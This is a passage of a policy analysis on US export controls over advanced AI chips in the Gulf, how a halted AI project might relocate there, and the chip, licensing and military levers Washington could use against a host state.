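The remaining chips are those that G42, Humain and later Qai run for themselves. Nobody outside these companies and the two governments seems to know how many are installed. For a year, G42 and Humain have each had permission to buy 35,000 GB300s. Since July, G42 and its cloud arm Core42 have been able to buy more without a licence, so G42's total could already be higher. Some of Core42's machines are in the US, where marshals could enforce a halt in person. Core42 is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis.

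Even the locally run machines have American ties. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42 and has a seat on its board, and its director might well notice if G42 moved tens of thousands of chips to an unnamed new customer. The two companies have a binding agreement on security and export rules, with financial penalties and arbitration in London, though it appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates. Humain has no comparable public agreement with Amazon or Nvidia, so a Saudi project would probably be easier to hide from its American partners.

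### What 35,000 chips could train

The approved amount is enough for a very large training run. Training is mostly arithmetic, so its size is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. A GB300 can sustain roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds:

35,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

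That is 30 times the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the full stock would pass it in a little over three days. A project that took 100 days would need only about 1,160 chips, which fit into 17 of Nvidia's standard racks and draw less than 4 MW. A ruler could therefore break the proposed ban with a small part of an ordinary data centre and would not need Stargate.

The figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is reasonable. Nvidia rates each processor at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic, long standard for training. Large runs typically achieve 30–40% of the rated speed because chips spend time waiting for data from one another, and 40% of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ is 10¹⁵. Developers who train in less precise 8-bit arithmetic can go faster because the rated speed doubles. The chip count is less certain, because "GB300" is strictly the name of a module with two of these processors, but most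 reports use it for a single one. If the Commerce Department meant modules, the totals for 35,000 GB300s would double.

| Case | Chips | Useful operations per chip per second | Days | Total FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hurried run on part of the stock | 10,000 | 0.7 × 10¹⁵ | 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Humain's October plan in full | 27,000 | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 23 |
| The amount approved in November 2025 | 35,000 | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 30 |
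| Qai's whole allowance, with 8-bit training | 100,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 180 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 230 |

The training run in every case would exceed the proposed ban's limit, but that limit is far below what frontier models use. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The run on 35,000 chips would be about 14 times the size of GPT-4's and a little over half the size of Grok 4's. Developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training. Epoch found that the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and if that pace has held, they now use several times 10²⁷ FLOP. The Gulf run would then be less than a tenth the size of the largest American one.

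A laboratory also needs more computing power than a single training run uses. Before the main run, researchers test ideas in many smaller ones, and afterwards they train the model further on tasks such as programming. They also need chips to run the model for themselves and for any customers. If all this work had to share 35,000 chips, the main run would get only some of them.

A team that brought its weights would need much less computing power. It could finish an interrupted run, or train a finished model further, without repeating the work already done in America. It could also use most of the chips to run many copies of the model as research assistants. 35,000 chips would be a serious resource for such a team, even if American laboratories had many times more. A team that brought only its knowledge would have to train a model from scratch or build on one that someone else had published,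 and the result would probably be well behind the frontier.

### How long the machines would last after a cutoff

If Washington responded by stopping all deliveries, the chips already in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi would keep working, since Nvidia says it builds no remote off switch into them. They would wear out slowly. According to Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia chips of an earlier generation. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. The actual loss would be lower, because a restart or repair fixes many faults.

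At that rate, a stock of 35,000 chips would lose fewer than 900 during a 100-day run and still have about 26,000 after three years. Technicians could keep some racks going with parts from others. Liquid cooling, power supplies and network equipment also fail, and a single missing part can idle a rack of 72 chips, so a host would be wise to stock spares before taking in a project.

Losing software support would hurt less at first, because Nvidia's software already on the machines would keep working and an experienced team would bring its own training code. The team would lose the manufacturer's help with difficult faults and, over time, security fixes. Going without those fixes could matter a good deal to a project that American intelligence agencies would want to break into.

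Chinese developers have shown that a team can do good work with chips it can no longer buy. In 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which the United States had banned from sale to China in October 2023. But that run was small by frontier standards, and DeepSeek could also draw on a large pool of Chinese engineers and a domestic chip industry that no Gulf state has.

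Obsolescence would harm the project more than wear would, and its speed would depend on what other developers were doing. If the halt covered one company, its American rivals would keep buying better chips. Nvidia's partners in Israel already plan to use Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell generation that includes the GB300. If the largest training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, a fixed stock of chips with a tenth of the computing power of those runs today would have a fortieth or less in a year. Better training methods would help the Gulf project, but its rivals would be using better methods too. If the halt were general and others obeyed it, the largest runs would stop growing and old chips could stay competitive for years.

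A cutoff would therefore do little to stop the first training run. It would immediately hinder any plan to expand, and within a year or two it would hinder a project that had to keep up with active competitors. No other supplier could easily fill the gap, since EnterpriseAM notes that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approval. To prevent the run itself, Washington would have to deter the ruler beforehand, or interfere with the machines, the staff or the power supply within about three months.

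### The argument over building so much abroad

Americans disagree about whether exporting these chips gives the United States leverage over the Gulf or surrenders it. The Commerce Department presents the Qatar deal as a way to secure America's lead. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that the region was making itself "an integral part of America's global compute footprint" and that American cloud companies and the Gulf were now locked in to each other. On this view, data centres full of American chips and tenants keep Gulf rulers from acting against Washington, and refusing to sell the chips would have led those rulers to buy from Huawei.

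Chavez accepts much of this, and thinks that leaving the market to China would be worse than the risk of leaks. But he doubts that a licence gives Washington much say over a machine once it is abroad. He worries about what he calls drift, in which an operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each step looks minor, but no American official ever assesses the site that results. He also argues that US officials can see little of who trains which models in data halls that a Gulf company runs itself, and that no single US agency is responsible for watching. That leaves Washington with blunt measures, such as revoking licences, after the harm is done.

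Chavez wrote in October 2025, before the United States approved the first large sales to G42 and Humain. Some of the gaps he described have since narrowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security now keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the Qatar deal includes rules on physical and remote access that the bureau is to monitor continuously. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to focus more on compliance in the Gulf after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Huang has returned to the job, so that forecast may not hold.

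These safeguards were also designed mainly to keep chips and computing power from China, and a fleeing project would pose a different problem. The chips would stay in the building named on the licence, and the approved company would still run them. The new users would be Americans with clean records, so an identity check meant to catch Chinese buyers would probably let them through. Inspectors who could read the machines' logs might see that someone was using 20,000 chips for a single job, but would have trouble telling whether the job was training an Arabic model for schools or continuing a run halted in San Francisco. They would need to know what was being trained. Chavez proposes monitoring this while the machines run, for countries whose courts and regulators cannot provide credible oversight.

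He also sees a danger that the United States could instead come to depend on the Gulf. Gulf money helps to fund American AI companies and their data centres, and firms that rely on it might press Washington to be lenient with Gulf governments. If Washington threatened a Gulf state over a fleeing project, Microsoft and Oracle, with expensive equipment there, would have good reason to ask for a quiet settlement.

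## Chip licences and how Washington could withdraw them

If a quiet settlement failed, Washington's most direct penalty would be to cut off the host's supply of chips. It could do this even though factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's processors. US export rules cover both American goods and foreign goods that are the "direct product" of certain American technology, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The rules still apply after a manufacturer in a third country builds the chip into a server.

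### From the 2023 licences to country-by-country deals

Gulf buyers have needed US permission for advanced chips only since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on these chips in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS extended the licence requirement to many more places, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, because it had seen Chinese companies use third countries to get restricted goods.

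In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to replace this arrangement with a worldwide one. Its Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes how buyers that accepted security conditions would still get large numbers of chips. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced models under export control.

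On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same month, it agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE. Gulf access to chips has since depended on a separate deal with each government, but the 2023 licence requirement has stayed in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS reminded exporters that they also need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is.

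### The UAE's list of approved recipients

The UAE has the best terms of the three. The BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July 2026. It removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and the other for missiles. It also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, made up of Washington's closest export-control partners, which can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. BIS cited the UAE's help in the Iran war as one reason.

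Advanced chips are the exception. The rule still requires a licence to send them to the UAE or transfer them within it, unless the final recipient and every end user are approved entities, which BIS has cleared by name or category. BIS currently enforces its general chip licence requirement only for countries on certain lists of concern, so without this provision, removing the UAE from those lists would have let anyone there buy the chips freely.

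| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and grantees, and everyone else | Only if BIS adds them | Only if BIS adds them | Not applicable |

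Neither Anthropic nor MGX is on the list, although BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX. Companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

The words "every end user" would matter to a fleeing project because US export rules treat giving a chip to a new user in the same country as a transfer, which needs the same permission as a shipment from abroad. If G42 handed a hall of chips to a company the team had just set up in Abu Dhabi, the handover would break the existing rule, even if Washington issued no new order.

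G42 might avoid this by hiring the researchers itself, or by keeping the machines and renting out their computing power. A ministry could also hire the team directly, since the rule approves government agencies but excludes their contractors. BIS is not known to have ruled on any such arrangement. Approval does not override *end-use controls*, the rules that require a licence because of what an item is used for, or by whom, so BIS could still restrict one use of the chips without restricting the rest of G42's business.

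### Must G42 become American?

G42's approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule's preamble adds that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to reapply to keep their status. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a note for the law firm Skadden, gives the deadline as 10 April, probably because it counts 270 days from 14 July, when the Federal Register printed the rule, rather than from 10 July, when the rule took effect. Both the rule and its preamble give 6 April.

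It is unclear what G42 would have to do. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how seriously to take it. Registering the company in an American state might be enough, or Washington might want an American firm to own most of it. A compromise could put only the most sensitive parts of G42 under a separate, US-controlled board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 has said only that it already has substantial American ties and keeps its options under review.

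Some of the specialists think the deadline gives Washington a chance to check whether Emirati chips or know-how have started reaching China. Others see it as leverage in the wider economic relationship, or as a step towards a US government stake like the one it took in Intel. Washington could easily have more than one of these motives.

Either outcome would make it harder for the UAE to shelter a fleeing project. If G42 became a genuinely American company, a US halt order could bind it directly, and the UAE would lose the company best equipped to host the project. G42 would also have trouble selling foreign governments data centres free of US law. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of that business. If G42 stays Emirati, it will need a favourable decision from Washington by the spring.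 The administration could punish it simply by not acting, which makes the threat more credible than one that needs several agencies to agree.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still under the 2023 licence requirement and have no comparable list of approved companies. Humain can buy only what its licences allow, and US export regulations let Washington revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. Delay can also work as a penalty. In 2025 Humain waited six months for the Commerce Department to approve its first big Nvidia shipment.

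Qatar's November 2026 agreement gives it a good argument if Washington later refuses a licence, but probably no right that an American court would enforce.

BIS could cut off either country with a letter. To remove the UAE's privileges permanently, it would have to amend a published regulation, but that would add only a few days. Export-control rules are exempt from the usual public comment period, and the July rule took effect the day BIS made it public. The UAE could prepare more easily for a cutoff, however, because G42's suppliers no longer have to file a licence application for each order. G42 could therefore stockpile chips and spare parts before April with less American scrutiny than Humain would face.

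### The November rule on remote access

Under earlier export controls, a Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best processors but could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre, and BIS had advised that selling computing power in this way was not an export. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 changes this for certain customers. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted company.

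A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela but not the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates a GB300 processor at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

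2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP per processor

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 processors

BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest result, and this chip scores higher in 4-bit arithmetic, so the true limit is nearer 200 processors. Even 300 would take more than a year to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, if each sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Any serious training project would therefore be well above the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that limit as a small order, without a licence.

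Suppliers must find out how a data centre's operator checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. BIS also adds up the computing power at linked sites, so a customer could not escape the limit by spreading its work across the network of smaller centres that the UAE is now considering.

For a host, the most important change is that the rule covers chips already on its soil. If a centre starts serving a restricted company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission (National Law Review, 2026). Whoever runs the machines must get that permission, even if someone else imported them, and WilmerHale finds no exception for centres run by American companies. Centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to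 keep serving them.

### Could the rule reach a halted project?

As written, the rule would not stop a team of Americans working in Abu Dhabi, because their company would be headquartered in the UAE or the United States and the rule does not depend on whether Washington has halted their work. It could still apply because of who their customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule covers a data-centre customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. A project that had lost its American customers might well look for Chinese ones, and if it found any, the Gulf data centre would need a US licence to keep hosting it.

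BIS could also send a company a letter saying that particular items need a licence, which the rule allows when there is an unacceptable risk that a restricted customer will use them. BIS could plausibly claim that risk if the team were looking for Chinese money, but the claim would be weak if the team had a generous Emirati patron. BIS might then use the power over weapons of mass destruction that it probably used in June, if it could argue that the halted model would help someone build them.

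An amendment would be simpler. BIS could extend the list of restricted customers to anyone who continues work that the US government has ordered stopped. The duties on suppliers, the treatment of linked sites and the control over installed chips would then apply with little redrafting. The change could also be quick. BIS issued the November rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and put it into force three days after announcing it.

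Applying the amendment would be harder, because a customer's headquarters is much easier to check than the purpose of its training run. A workable version would probably name the project's company and its leading staff, and BIS would have to keep adding names as the team set up new companies.

BIS may also lack the legal power to control a service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. Extending the rule from Chinese companies to Americans who had broken a halt order would stretch its authority further. This doubt might matter little in practice, because Nvidia and Microsoft would be unlikely to defy BIS during a court case, which could easily outlast the training run.

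Washington could also place controls on the team itself. The October 2022 rules limited what Americans could do for advanced chip projects abroad, even where no US-controlled goods were involved. BIS could try to write a similar ban on helping a halted project. It could enforce that ban against anyone who wanted to return home, without the cooperation of a Gulf data centre.

The November rule made flight easier in one respect. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. No export control written specifically for weights remains. A halt order would therefore need its own ban on sending them abroad, as the June order reportedly had, and the ban would have to take effect before the team copied the files.

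### How a cutoff would unfold

Suppose a halted team starts work in a G42 data centre in March 2027 and American intelligence finds out. BIS would probably begin with letters to Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips, telling them they now need a licence to supply G42. The Commerce Secretary could approve this in a day, though he would be very unlikely to act against Abu Dhabi without the president's consent. Suppliers would hold back their next shipments almost at once. The letters would not affect the chips G42 already had, which could be enough for the team's first training run.

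BIS could also remove G42 and Core42 from the list of approved entities within days, or let their status lapse on 6 April. With Humain or Qai, it would suspend licences instead. The American companies on the UAE list could still receive chips, so Stargate UAE might keep growing while G42 added no chips of its own. That would spare US businesses much of the cost, which makes this step more believable than a ban on the whole country. Government agencies would also keep their access unless BIS removed them too, which would penalise the armed forces of a military partner.

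Losing approved status limits what G42 can bring into the UAE, but ordinary customers in most of Europe can currently buy the same chips without a licence. G42 could have new machines delivered to a site in France and let the team use them from Abu Dhabi. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary extend the licence requirement to more countries. Using that power against France to punish G42 would cause a quarrel with Europe.

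BIS could close the gap by putting G42 on the *Entity List*. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign parties on this list, and BIS usually refuses it. A listing applies to the company wherever it operates. It would also cover much more than chips, including network equipment, design software and many foreign goods with at least 25% American content. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on listings by majority vote.

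The committee can move fast when the White House wants it to. In May 2019 the Commerce Department announced that it was listing Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and the ban took effect a day later. Within a week the department had to issue a temporary licence for some transactions, partly because American rural networks used Huawei equipment. Listing G42 would cause similar trouble for Microsoft and OpenAI, which have operations running or under construction in its data centres. Listing only the project's new company would do almost no harm to the United States, but the host could replace that company with another.

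If the committee hesitated, BIS could issue a temporary denial order on its own, without first hearing from the company. Such an order bars a company from dealing in US-controlled goods for up to 180 days.

A listing would end technical support. American engineers would need a licence to send parts or controlled software, and since December 2024 BIS has treated a new licence key for commercial software as a new export of the software. A general prohibition also bars anyone, American or not, from repairing, financing or moving an item they know is involved in an export violation. Most technicians with other business in the United States would probably stay away, though the team could carry on without them for months.

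Washington could do all this in two or three weeks, well before the end of a 100-day training run. A ruler might still hope to let the team finish, keep the model, and then offer to send the researchers home in return for chips. How well this worked would depend on which measures Washington had taken. BIS can restore approved status or a suspended licence whenever the administration wishes, but removing a company from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote of the committee, so any one department could block it. To deter such a plan, Washington would have to persuade the ruler beforehand that a listing would outlast the team's stay.

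### Pax Silica, Congress and a tax on overseas data centres

The UAE and Qatar have also made a political promise to protect AI technology. Both belong to Pax Silica, a group the Trump administration set up in 2025 to secure supplies needed for AI. On 15 November 2026 they signed its San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Saudi Arabia did not sign. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week.

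The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the declaration as committing its signatories to protect sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, against "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors". Weights taken out of the United States against an order would fit "illicit transfer" quite well. If Abu Dhabi accepted them, it would be breaking its commitment in front of countries whose chips, machines and capital it needs. A team that brought only its knowledge would be a less clear case, and the host could say that it was not a hostile actor.

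These accounts mention no penalty for breaking the declaration, and its members are still deciding what to do together. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) describes five proposed working groups, including one on the security of superintelligence, and reports that members discussed what the groups could achieve in six months. Washington could use Pax Silica to ask its partners to promise in advance that they would turn away halted projects, but it is not known to have done so.

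Congress could give the chip controls a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology through the cloud. A company registered in Abu Dhabi would presumably count as foreign even if all its staff were American. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Like the kill-switch bill, it will lapse on 3 January if it has not become law.

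Members of Congress who want stricter chip rules have often tried to add them to the annual defence act, which nearly always passes. In 2025 they tried this with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The bill dealt with who gets scarce chips first, so it would have given Washington little new power over a Gulf host.

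President Trump also threatened on 20 November to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He admitted that he had not yet told his staff, and he gave no rate or starting date. Only Congress can create a new tax. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* adds that he did not say whether the tax would cover data centres that American companies only lease. That could decide whether it applied to Stargate UAE, because G42 owns the site.

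No detailed proposal is known to have followed by early December. Three days after the threat, the Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal, which favours American operators, so the administration does not seem to be acting on the threat in the Gulf. Investors still have to allow for the possibility that it will. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes a new policy risk to $153 billion of planned data centres in the region. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, argues that uncertainty about US policy could give regional technology companies an edge.

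If Congress passed such a tax and it drove American companies out of the Gulf, Washington would lose some of its control over the region's computing power. Gulf companies would take over data halls and power supplies that Microsoft or OpenAI would otherwise have used, and fewer of the people running the machines would have to obey a US halt order.

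## US protection after the Iran war

Losing American military help could hurt the host much sooner than a chip cutoff, which might not hurt a fleeing project until after its first training run. Iran struck all three states this year, the fighting has never fully stopped, and much of their defence against ballistic missiles is American.

### What Washington has promised

The firmest US defense commitments, such as those to Japan and the members of NATO, are treaties that the Senate approved by a two-thirds vote. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no such treaty. Presidents acting alone made the US promises to them, and a president can drop most of those promises just as easily.

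Qatar has the most explicit promise. On 29 September 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14353, which treats any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to the United States. A large data centre could arguably count as critical infrastructure. *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the order's promise of "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, and calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country. But the order's text, published as the White House's *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), depends on Congress providing the money and gives Qatar no right that a court could enforce. Trump or a successor could revoke it with a signature. AP's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* (2025) said it was unclear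 how much weight the pledge would carry.

The war did not settle that question. When Iran attacked Qatar in February, the United States was already fighting Iran for its own reasons.

President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a title it shares only with India, in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024). According to RUSI's *Defence and Connectivity*, an analysis by a British defence institute, the statement promised unprecedented cooperation in areas such as joint training but gave no details. One analyst in the UAE told Breaking Defense (2024) that the title might make it easier to buy American missile defences. The title does not commit the United States to defend the UAE. The two countries also have a 1994 defence cooperation agreement, updated in 2019, that covers joint exercises, arms transfers and the storage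 of US equipment in the UAE. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*, the two governments signed a letter of intent in 2025 to build a fuller partnership.

Saudi Arabia had wanted a treaty. In November 2025 it got a Strategic Defense Agreement, which the Senate has not voted on, and major non-NATO ally status, which Qatar has held since 2022. The White House said the agreement would help American arms companies work in the kingdom and bring in Saudi money towards US costs, but it announced no duty to defend Saudi Arabia. Ally status does have a basis in statute and brings privileges such as priority for surplus American equipment, but it includes no security guarantee. A president can end it with 30 days' notice to Congress.

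If a ruler sheltered a fleeing project, Washington could therefore withdraw nearly all of these promises without breaking American law. The ruler would worry more about losing the practical help that has developed alongside them.

### Bases, interceptors and early warning

Before the war, about 10,000 US personnel worked at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Its air operations centre directs US flights across the region. American aircraft also use Al Dhafra in the UAE and Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. These bases help deter attacks, because an enemy that hits the host country may kill Americans and bring the United States into the fight. They also make the host a target for anyone already at war with the United States.

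All three states own Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles near the end of their flight. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also own THAAD, an American system that hits ballistic missiles at much higher altitudes. Their own soldiers can fire these weapons, but they need American interceptors, spare parts and technicians. US satellites also help by detecting the heat of a launch before ground radars can see the missile. A ballistic missile from Iran can reach Abu Dhabi within minutes, so an early alert gives crews valuable time.

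### How the defences held up

The UAE took more Iranian missiles and drones than any other country. By its own count, it had shot down 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones by 10 May. The attacks killed 15 people and injured about 245. They also damaged Dubai's airport, the Habshan gas complex and an aluminium plant that may need a year to recover.

In Saudi Arabia, the Ras Tanura oil refinery and the US embassy in Riyadh were damaged, and Iranian attacks killed three civilians and two American soldiers. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's gas export plants.

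The UAE's defences worked well. In the first three days they intercepted 161 of the 174 ballistic missiles they tracked, and the other 13 fell into the sea. They also stopped 645 of 689 drones, or about 94%, and 44 got through. If they had stopped only 80%, about 138 would have got through, three times as many. A modest loss of warning time or ammunition can therefore greatly increase the damage.

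American equipment mattered most against ballistic missiles. The UAE used THAAD, Patriot and a South Korean system against these, and had Israeli, Russian and Emirati weapons for other threats. Crews commonly fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, so 551 interceptions could have used about 1,100. Lockheed Martin delivered roughly 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors to all customers in 2025. Even if systems other than Patriot fired half of the 1,100, the UAE alone would need most of a year's output at that rate to refill its stocks, while US forces and other buyers were waiting for the same missiles.

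### The data centres that did not recover

Iran also attacked the industry that a fleeing project would depend on. In early March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone exploded near one in Bahrain. The strikes cut power and damaged buildings, and water from firefighting caused further damage. EnterpriseAM reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the Bahrain site had supplied intelligence to the US military. In April the Guards said they had also targeted an Oracle data centre in Dubai, where the authorities reported minor damage to Oracle's building.

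Six months later, in two notices dated 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). A zone is a cluster of one or more data centres, and cloud companies copy data between nearby zones so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the service. In Bahrain the attacks disabled a second zone in April, before Amazon had restored the first. Amazon said the damage exceeded what the system was designed to survive, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had already moved to other regions by then.

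A halted team could protect its model more easily than its machines. The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives, and the team could keep copies in another country. But a single Iranian strike could end a training run by destroying chips that the team could not easily replace after a US cutoff. Amazon can shift work to other data centres when one of its sites fails. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that a Gulf operator without such a network has no obvious alternative.

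The UAE is considering dispersing its data centers and using underground and blast-resistant sites, but that would take longer than a fleeing team could wait. The attacks have also made Gulf states less certain of their American tenants. By mid-September, OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus announced 16 months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

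### Where the conflict stands

A ceasefire has been in place since 8 April, but both sides have broken it. A 14-point agreement in June soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the US and Iran were still deadlocked on 1 December, with the US Navy blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait. By 2 December, Trump was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026).

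Iran has mainly attacked shipping. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, relays a count of 31 attacks on ships in October, the most in any month of the war, and about 19 in the first 18 days of November. Iran also hit a factory in Bahrain on 21 November. Saudi Arabia faces attacks from the Houthis too, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis struck the PIF tower in Riyadh twice within a week in November, injuring 11 people in the second strike. A Saudi-led coalition is bombing them in return.

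Data centres could be hit again. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened in late November that if Trump resumes the war, Iran will attack the data centres American companies are building in the region. IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century* notes that he named no site. His forecast of a crisis worse than 1929 is poorly supported, since most American computing power is elsewhere, but Iran has already shown that it can destroy individual buildings. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* makes much the same distinction. Because the threat was against American companies, a project next to Microsoft's machines would share their risk, while one in a hall that G42 or Humain ran alone might attract less attention.

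### How the UAE turned military help into chips

The UAE lobbied Washington against starting the war, but after Iran attacked it, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel. It also helped keep oil moving through Hormuz. According to a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Emirati officials went directly to the White House during the war to ask again for better export treatment. They argued that India had received better trade terms after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official told the Journal that the UAE had shown it was a reliable ally by deciding to fight. In July the Commerce Department granted the favourable terms that G42 now has.

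The war probably sped up and widened a deal that was already under way. Washington had approved G42's first large purchase months before the first strike. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

Another, less flattering explanation is that four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million of income from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. Before the November elections, Democrats promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. They can begin in January, three months before G42's approval expires.

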